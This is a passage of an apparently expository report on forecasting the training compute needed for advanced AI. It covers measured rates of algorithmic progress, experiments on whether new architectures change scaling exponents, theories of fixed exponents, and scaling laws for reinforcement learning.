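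Alexander thinks the error came from measuring progress on an easy task. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress differs by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already made the obvious savings in reaching AlexNet's performance, whereas progress at the frontier of AI is hard. Gains that grow with scale would produce the same pattern. Matching a 2012 classifier takes little compute, so a study that holds performance at that level measures f(C) at small C, while frontier developers get the gain at large C.

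Alexander takes some comfort from this history. Progress since 2020 has behaved like a multiplier on compute, and Cotra's formula was usable, but one wrong value in it was enough to make her forecast date wrong. The blogger Nostalgebraist had briefly pointed to the same input as a weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, another early critic, objected that Cotra had used a single fixed rate where she needed a range of values that could change over time.

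The corrected value may not hold if spending slows, because Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain per year comes from a period when physical compute grew 3.6-fold per year. If part of that gain came from running existing methods at larger scale, a slowdown in spending would reduce both the gain and the growth in physical compute. Effective compute would then grow more slowly than forecasters would expect if they treated the two as independent.

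### Whether the historical rate includes paradigm changes

A natural defence of using a smooth rate is that the years 2012 to 2023 already include a paradigm change, the transformer, so extrapolating the average rate from those years allows for more changes of that size. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved on earlier designs by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A comparable advance from the next architecture would change forecasts only modestly, though it would be a large event for engineers.

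More recent evidence also supports the defence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and tests what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, yet a straight line through the earlier data only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

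The estimate for the transformer is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' formula gives every architecture the same exponents. Under that formula, a transformer can only cut the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6%, so the gain is almost the same at every scale (6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25). The team also tried formulas with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, and these predicted held-out results about equally well. The team therefore could not tell from the data whether progress had shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope. They also acknowledged that no pair of models in the dataset showed a gain of even 10,000, let alone 22,000.

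Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the historical total from experiments on individual improvements. They could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold by 2023. On a log scale, 72% of it came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They conclude that progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of refinement. An average over a decade with one big jump is a poor guide to the next five years, which may or may not contain another.

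The yearly rate of progress may also count the same jump many times. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts models, transformers in which each token passes through only part of the network, might grow larger each year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design has a constant gain of 2 over ordinary transformers. A researcher who compares the series with ordinary transformers therefore finds no yearly progress, but one who compares it with LSTMs finds progress of 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale.

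The constant gain of 2 is doubtful. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP in the other.

Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to derive a total efficiency gain of about 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did, and about 155x if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. The compute requirement halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even in the second case, most of the progress comes from the transformer.

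Scale probably does not explain everything. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. He also observes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. His own 2024 estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and he reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

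The defence is sound for a successor that does the same job as the transformer with less compute. Even then, the historical rate is only a rough average, and part of it will continue only if compute keeps growing. Ho and colleagues also measured progress on a fixed task, predicting text, and left out improvements made after pretraining. Their data include no change that made text prediction less relevant, and the smooth rate doesn't account for one.

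### How the measurement changes the rate

Much of the measured gain comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing losses, because the training texts differed. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better models as much as 3.7 times. If the two multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. Better models alone contributed a factor of about 1.2 a year.

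The gains from data and models were mostly independent. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. All the recipes were for transformers, but the result suggests that another architecture trained on text would keep most of the benefit of better text. A method that learned in an entirely different way might keep very little of it, so effective compute built up with one method does not automatically carry over to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a future paradigm that does not rely on training data for its abilities, and treats data improvements as irrelevant to it.

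Patel and Han warn against reading their factor of 3.7 as the whole value of work on models. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory. A 2019 recipe that breaks down at 10^25 FLOP has no performance there for a newer one to match, so f is undefined at that scale. The benefit of careful data selection may shrink as models grow, because large models can learn from nearly everything, including poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Forethought cites a study in which, with enough compute, it was best not to filter the data at all.

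Other measurements give very different rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of about 6× a year. It takes the slope of capability against compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. The slopes differ enough between families that the gain could be anywhere from 1× to 50×, and the calculation assumes that new methods leave the slope unchanged. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and it includes post-training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* looks for progress with the amount of data and model size held fixed.

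| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Models with the same data and size | About 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | About 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | About 2.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores of frontier models | About 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

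Anson Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He finds it hard to believe that architecture and training algorithms explain that much improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released in late 2024, are nearly six years apart. At tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

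Even a single company with complete records must choose the compute budget at which to measure the gain from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about 3. The company could instead test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5. The smaller figure is the right one if compute stops growing. Davidson is interested in this case because AI systems that automate AI research might improve their own methods much faster than anyone could build new chips.

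He thinks the bias is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute does not grow much in between. Frequent comparisons prevent a company from counting the transformer's advantage over the LSTM again each year, but they understate the gain for a distant target. With the two curves above, a company that switched methods while aiming at targets that require 10^24 FLOP on the old curve would record a gain of 2.2 in the year of the switch and nothing afterwards. A forecaster whose requirement is 10^32 FLOP on the old curve needs the gain at 10^32, which is 46.

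Using 2.2 in place of 46 makes the requirement about 21 times too high. The forecast date is then about 1.3 years too late if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 2.4 years too late if it grows 3.6-fold. If the new exponent were 0.10, the company would record a gain of 10 at the switch instead of the correct 100,000. The date would be about four years too late at the faster growth rate and about seven at the slower one.

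## Experiments on whether new architectures scale differently

A successor to the transformer could change a forecast by months or by many years, depending on how much it changes the scaling exponent. Researchers can compare the exponents of two designs by training both at a range of sizes on the same text and measuring how quickly their losses fall as compute grows. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer clearly changed the exponent. Most later alternatives have nearly the same exponent as the transformer, but the experiments used many orders of magnitude less compute than the forecasts assume.

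### The LSTM and the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer and an LSTM typical of the years before transformers. The 2017-style model differs from the modern one in its activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer), normalization, position encoding and schedule for lowering the learning rate. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. With 40 tokens of C4 text per parameter, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 nats per token, and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute.

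The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reduce the reducible loss to 3.4 nats per token, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5 nats. With these exponents, the gap nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gap is about 77 times, somewhat above the 20 to 50 times that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates for about 10^19 FLOP.

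At a fixed loss, the modern transformer's four newer parts together gave a gain of only 1.33. The difference between 0.093 and 0.089 may come from tuning. If real, it would widen the modern transformer's advantage about fourfold between the largest of these experiments and 10^32 FLOP. The team also compared two optimizers, Adam and the older SGD, and again got nearly parallel curves.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at that scale. The switch to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, correcting the rule that put too much compute into model size contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

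The top-down estimate of 10^32 already includes most of this gain, because the Hoffmann law describes a model that has both of the large factors, the transformer architecture and a good balance of model size and data. This is a practical example of the team's finding that measured progress depends on the reference model.

The experiments are very small, and the extrapolation is sensitive to their results. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that the LSTM might scale better with better settings, since few people have studied how to scale one. Their models read only 128 tokens at a time, which may understate the transformer's advantage, because earlier work attributed its better scaling to its use of long contexts.

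The transformer's exponent also varies a great deal between studies. Its compute exponent is 0.154 in the Hoffmann law but 0.093 in Gundlach and colleagues' study, a larger difference than the one between their transformer and their LSTM. They attribute the difference between the studies to different data and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Exponents are therefore comparable only within a study.

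### Earlier evidence on architecture and data

Before these experiments, many researchers thought that the data largely determined the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that exponents changed little across architectures or optimizers, and several theories that derive scaling from properties of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation from the statistics of language is a theory of this kind. There was already some evidence against this view, because Droppo and Elibol had found in 2021 that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on recorded speech.

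The broadest early comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), also suggested that architecture affects scaling. The team trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the ranking of architectures changed with scale. On a set of language tests, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored slightly higher than the standard transformer at the smallest size but about three points lower at the largest. The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, with a slope of 0.54, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 for close variants and 0.25 for Performer, which approximates attention with less computation.

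These slopes are not the exponents a forecaster needs, because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so larger models did not get more data, and because they did not subtract a loss floor. They also warn that they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model badly. The study supports the general claim that a promising small model can disappoint at a larger size better than it supports any particular extrapolation.

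The paper also shows that comparing architectures by loss can mislead. Its MLP-Mixer models replace attention with a fixed way of mixing tokens, but only in the part of the network that reads the input. The largest MLP-Mixer reached the same loss as the second-largest standard transformer, but scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while the transformer scored 78.3. A forecaster who treated the two designs as equivalent at equal loss would have badly overrated the MLP-Mixer.

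### Recurrent and hybrid models

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM carry forward a fixed-size memory as they read. The xLSTM is a redesign of the LSTM by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer et al., 2025) compared it with an ordinary transformer in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had a lower loss at equal compute over a range of almost five orders of magnitude of compute, and the two models' curves of loss against compute were nearly parallel. Recurrence alone therefore does not explain the old LSTM's poor scaling.

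Much of the xLSTM's advantage arises because the compute used by attention grows with the square of the context length, while the xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to it. Beck and colleagues tested contexts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and the advantage increased with length. But at a fixed length, attention takes up a smaller share of a transformer's total compute as the model gets wider, so this saving should shrink in very large models. That may be why the xLSTM's curve is slightly flatter.

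Beck and colleagues measured slopes of about 0.05, a third of the exponent in the Hoffmann law, because they fitted the total loss without subtracting its irreducible part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all fits without this subtraction give about 0.05. The two exponents are compatible, because if the reducible loss is a third of the total and falls with compute at an exponent of 0.154, the total falls at an exponent of roughly 0.05.

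Such fits can easily miss a difference that matters to a forecast. If a new architecture's exponents were 10% larger than the transformer's, the slower judge's requirement would fall about sixfold, but a fit without a floor would give a slope of about 0.056 instead of 0.051. Beck and colleagues' slopes for the transformer alone range from 0.047 to 0.050, depending on the number of tokens per parameter.

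Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. Recurrent layers are better at tracking a changing state, such as the value of a variable in a program, while attention is better at retrieving an exact detail from much earlier in the text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced the attention in three of every four layers with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. They trained matching sets of transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the Hoffmann formula to each set.

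The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When the team gave all three designs the same exponents, the hybrid's data coefficient (B in the formula) was 12% lower than the transformer's, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With a data exponent of 0.22, this means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to reduce the data term to a given level. The saving in total compute is smaller. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5 times.

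Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why the exponents stay the same. They treat language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks and suggest that a more expressive architecture can learn a larger share of them, which lowers the data coefficient without changing the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. The savings they project grow with model size, but their 95% interval for the difference in loss at 10^22 FLOP includes zero.

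*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits a sum of two power laws, one for parameters and one for data, to ten architectures, including a full-attention transformer and hybrids that use Mamba-2, a state-space model related to recurrent networks. The form of the formula, at least, does not seem specific to transformers.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens and can write several at once, usually still use a transformer as their network. An influential study estimated that training one takes 16 times as much compute as training an ordinary language model to the same quality. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this figure.

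Part of the gap came from the scoring. Researchers had scored diffusion models with an upper bound on their loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the tokens. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 17.8 this way. When they calculated the exact loss for the order in which the model actually fills in tokens, the gap for the same models fell to 12.8. They then reduced it to 3.0 by having the model write in blocks of four tokens and splitting the network into one part for the finished text and another for the current block. The exponents changed little across these steps. A test at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three times the largest budget in the fits, showed a similar gap.

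*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports a higher loss floor for diffusion models than for ordinary ones, which could mean they never reach the judge's target, however much compute they use. But the upper bound, which that study also used, may explain the difference. The study attributes it to the gap between the bound and the true loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models that learn to correct randomly substituted tokens, instead of filling in hidden ones, scale slightly better and might eventually overtake ordinary language models. The largest model in its fits had 570 million parameters.

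The exponents below are for compute. Only the fits by Beck and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do not subtract the loss floor. The hybrid's figures follow from Merrill and colleagues' separate exponents for model size and data.

| Design | Source | Compute tested (FLOP) | Its exponent, and the transformer's | Compute to match the transformer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gundlach and colleagues | Up to about 2 × 10^17 | 0.067, 0.093 | 7.9 to 29 times as much |
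| xLSTM | Beck and colleagues | 3 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^22 | 0.047, 0.050 | Less at every scale tested |
| Hybrid | Merrill and colleagues | Up to 10^21, checked at 2 × 10^23 | 0.111, 0.115 | About 0.65 times as much |
| Diffusion, whole text at once | Wang and colleagues | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 0.066, 0.062 | 12.8 times as much |
| Diffusion, blocks of four | Wang and colleagues | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 0.063, 0.062 | 3.0 times as much |

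### Why the exponents might be fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of all current language models, and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. They split the reducible loss into three parts:

reducible loss = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

Here τ is training time, counted in steps and weighted by the learning rate. The width m is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and the depth ℓ is its number of layers. The coefficients a, b and c depend on the design and the data.

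The first exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. In most contexts only a few next tokens are plausible, so the correct probabilities are concentrated on those few. As the softmax output approaches this distribution, training updates shrink, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, almost regardless of the data. The width term arises because a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap and interfere, and doubling the width halves the resulting error. The depth term arises because most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out.

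The exponent for compute follows from these three:

1. The number of parameters is proportional to m² × ℓ. The best shape keeps width and depth in a fixed ratio, so both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3).
2. A model that sees each token once takes training steps in proportion to its data, so the loss due to limited training falls as D^(−1/3).
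3. With equal exponents, the best use of more compute is to increase N and D equally. Each then grows as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

The predicted exponent of one sixth, or about 0.167, lies between the 0.154 implied by the original Hoffmann coefficients and the 0.178 implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones, so it fits the data behind the top-down estimate rather well. If Liu and Gore are right, a new design within their class can change the compute requirement only by a constant factor. For example, lowering the overall coefficient by 10% would cut the compute needed for any given loss by almost half, whether the original requirement was 10^20 or 10^32 FLOP.

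The theory agrees less well with other results. Merrill and colleagues' transformers had exponents of 0.25 for size and 0.21 for data, where the theory predicts one third for both. Liu and Gore suggest that such discrepancies arise because properties of the data determine the exponent early in training, while predictions are still vague, and softmax determines it later. This might explain the results from Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models. It is less convincing for Merrill and colleagues' formula, which predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained on 5.9 trillion tokens to within 0.3%. However, a fit can also compensate for a higher loss floor with larger exponents, so this disagreement is not decisive. Liu and Gore call their view a hypothesis that needs more verification.

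Liu and Gore's argument suggests three ways a design could fall outside the class. It could learn by some means other than matching sharply peaked probabilities through softmax, or it could represent features without overlap. Its layers could also act as successive steps of one smooth computation, in which case a simplified version of their model predicts that the depth term falls in inverse proportion to the cube of depth. Liu and Gore do not expect the field to give up softmax or peaked targets. They predict that mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, will stay in the class as long as the underlying mechanisms are unchanged.

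Some independent evidence supports the importance of the loss function. *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) studied perceptrons, which are single-layer networks. When the perceptrons were trained with logistic loss, the two-class counterpart of softmax training, their errors followed power laws as their weights grew. Those laws disappeared with squared error. The study also found power laws in small image classifiers, but it did not include a language model.

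### Two possible exceptions

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that modest changes to a transformer can steepen its scaling curve. One change deepens the network partway through training by copying a block of trained layers. Another adds a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between blocks and adds back an earlier representation of the input. In an ordinary transformer, the signal grows as it passes through the layers, so each later layer contributes relatively less, and the operator counteracts this.

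A transformer with both changes had a gain of 1.30 over an ordinary one at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. With the operator alone, the gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25. Making the ordinary transformer deeper gave a constant gain of 1.08. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model on another web collection with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the compute of the largest run in that fit. Its loss was slightly below the prediction, and the estimated gain was 1.8. They project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

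This is evidence against a strict reading of Liu and Gore, though both changes affect how a network uses its depth, which is one of the conditions for their exponents. Two or three orders of magnitude is also a short range for distinguishing a slightly larger exponent from a slowly changing coefficient. The effect of tuning may be more troubling for forecasters. When Chen and colleagues trained the transformer with the boundary operator using the ordinary transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent vanished. Other comparisons that found parallel curves may have missed improvements for the same reason.

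Mixture-of-experts models are the other possible exception. Chen and colleagues, like Forethought, cite evidence that the advantage of these models over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a constant gain, based on older comparisons. The results may differ because the newer work also adjusts the number or size of the experts as the compute budget grows, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge might make the gain depend on scale. This is the largest open uncertainty about a design already in wide use.

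### How far deployed models are still transformers

Several developers have already released hybrids, models that replace much of the attention with other mechanisms. Merrill and colleagues' examples include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. By April 2026, hybrids had reached 9 billion active parameters (the ones that process any given token) and 36 trillion training tokens. A single model with both would have taken only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Merrill and colleagues saw no consensus yet that the benefits were worth the cost and risk of switching. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so it is unclear how widely hybrids are used at the frontier.

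These hybrids still closely resemble transformers. Olmo Hybrid keeps Olmo 3's overall layout and full attention in every fourth layer, and it is still trained to predict the next token. Most of the Hoffmann law's assumptions about training still apply to it.

Developers also choose architectures for reasons other than training compute. Recurrent layers need far less memory when a model processes long texts. Nvidia has also released diffusion models, and Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models. A company that serves many users might use more training compute to get that speed, which would raise the compute requirement.

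### What a top-down number can absorb

For most of the changes above, a forecaster can adjust the compute estimate by a constant factor. A 1.5-fold gain from a hybrid lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to about 7 × 10^31. A switch to diffusion models would raise it to between 3 × 10^32 and 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP, which in the worst case delays the date by one to two years. Chen and colleagues' steeper curve, extrapolated to 10^32 FLOP, gives a gain of between 5 and 6 and brings the date forward by about a year. All of these effects are smaller than the hundredfold change from refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' runs.

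A successor that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM could bring the date forward by years. Suppose the successor and the transformer performed equally well at 10^17 FLOP and their scaling exponents had the same ratio as the transformer's and LSTM's in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The gain at 10^32 FLOP would be about 16,000-fold, enough to bring the date forward by four years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or by more than seven if it grows 3.6-fold. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the gain would be about 1,400-fold or 170,000-fold. A top-down estimate could account for this gain only after someone had built the architecture and measured its exponent at large scale.

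The multipliers for existing designs also come from a narrow range of compute. Merrill and colleagues fitted their formulas to runs of up to about 10^21 FLOP. At about 200 times that compute, the predictions for both 7-billion-parameter models were accurate to within 0.3%. At about 1,000 times, the prediction for a 32-billion-parameter transformer was off by 0.03 nats per token, nearly three times the slower judge's whole allowance of 0.011. Fits without a floor on loss give implausibly low values at forecast scales. Extending Wang and colleagues' curve for ordinary language models to 10^32 FLOP gives a loss of 0.43 nats per token, well below any estimate of the entropy of ordinary text.

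The evidence therefore supports using a constant multiplier up to perhaps 10^25 FLOP, one or two orders of magnitude beyond the largest controlled comparisons. Extrapolating the remaining seven orders of magnitude to 10^32 depends on theories like Liu and Gore's or Cagnetta and colleagues', which give different exponents for different reasons.

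## What reinforcement learning does to estimates based on pretraining

Those theories and experiments concern pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning (RL) takes a growing share of training compute, and the Hoffmann law has no term for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, says that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, then began in 2024 to focus on using RL to train models to write out chains of thought. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the two amounts had become about equal.

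### Rewards in place of the next token

In pretraining, the model gets a correction from every token of text, but in RL it gets one score for a whole attempt. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a typical procedure. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program or another model scores each answer. Training makes every token of the above-average answers more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely. All the tokens in an answer get the same credit, including those in useless or wrong steps.

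A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does. The signal is even sparser on long tasks. An agent editing a large program may work for hours before a set of tests passes or fails. Cotra's effective horizon length is meant to capture this kind of delay.

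The model also has to generate its own training data, which is expensive. In Khatri and colleagues' usual setup, 64 of 80 GPUs generated answers and only 16 updated the model. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the total arithmetic. It took up four fifths of the GPUs because chips do far less arithmetic per second when they produce text one token at a time. A FLOP of RL therefore costs more than a FLOP of pretraining, and a forecast that assumes one price for all FLOP will overstate how much training a budget can buy.

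Reinforcement learning also makes tasks an input to training. If all the model's answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time. Microsoft AI discards problems with success rates outside a chosen range, and Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. For agents, each task needs a working software environment with tools and tests, and more compute doesn't automatically produce more of these environments.

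The result also depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Microsoft AI limited answers to 8,000 tokens at the start of training and raised the limit in stages to 128,000. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of long answers recurs every time someone uses the model.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted the following law to RL runs with a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems:

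R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after C units of RL compute. R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited RL. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In their largest run, A was 0.645 and B was 1.7. With that exponent, a model has made 2% of its possible gain when compute reaches a tenth of Cmid, 50% at Cmid and 98% at ten times Cmid, so nearly all the improvement takes place over a hundredfold increase in compute.

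The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the team measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts at each. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out an irregular early phase, and it closely predicted the results for the next 50,000. They did the same for Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it at 45,000. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

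These are large experiments by academic standards, but 100,000 GPU-hours is little compute compared with the amounts forecasters consider. At the chip speed Microsoft AI quotes, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, it comes to 9 × 10^23 FLOP even if no chip is ever idle, which is eight orders of magnitude below 10^32.

The ceiling A is the mathematical counterpart of the irreducible loss E. Well above Cmid, the remaining shortfall A − R(C) shrinks as a power of compute, as reducible loss does, but much faster. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss under the published Hoffmann law, and about 98% of the remaining shortfall in Khatri and colleagues' largest run. A also depends on the model, the recipe and the problems, whereas E is supposed to be a property of language.

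Surprisingly small changes can move A. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using more problems per update. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. A forecaster who knows A for one model can therefore estimate roughly how much more RL can improve that model, but can infer very little about another model.

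A is also easy to get wrong. Khatri and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to data from their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the fit predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The curve with a built-in ceiling gave 0.645 for both ranges.

### How far the curves can be trusted

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this law against a simpler, log-linear one, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points. The log-linear law has no ceiling, but other groups use it because most RL runs end long before a ceiling becomes visible.

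The team trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone and on a mixture of mathematics and coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, bringing the total to nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two laws fit about equally well. On five benchmarks, each explained about 85% to 99% of the variation, and their percentages never differed by more than four points.

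Beyond it, the log-linear law predicted the mathematics-only run better. The run on mixed problems began to level off, and the law with a ceiling predicted it better. Predictions for mathematics were quite accurate under both, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Khatri and colleagues had tested their predictions only on problems from the same collection as the training problems, so Cheng and colleagues' test is harder and closer to what a forecaster needs.

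The two laws diverge quickly on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model trained on mixed problems scored 46% at step 200. With coefficients fitted to training steps, the log-linear law predicts a perfect score at about 9,700 steps, some 50 times the length of the fitted run, while the other law predicts a ceiling of 46%. On a coding benchmark, the fitted ceiling for the same run was 49% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they measured it in steps.

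Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both laws fit. In their simplified model, RL shifts probability towards the strategies that work among those the base model already has. Either law approximates the resulting curve over a limited range, but the bound on the error grows as the range widens. If this is right, careful fitting won't make either law reliable for long extrapolations.

The table compares these tests with the pretraining test from *Olmo Hybrid* and with the extrapolation behind a top-down estimate.

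| Extrapolation | Fitted up to | Checked at | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 steps | 350 steps | Nearly 2 in GPU-hours |
| Merrill and colleagues, pretraining | 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 |
| Top-down estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues' largest fixed-budget runs | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Nothing near 10^32 FLOP | 3 × 10^10 |

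A top-down estimate for RL, like the one Barnett and Besiroglu made for pretraining, would have almost no support. Researchers have checked RL curves over less than half an order of magnitude, and the target is many orders away.

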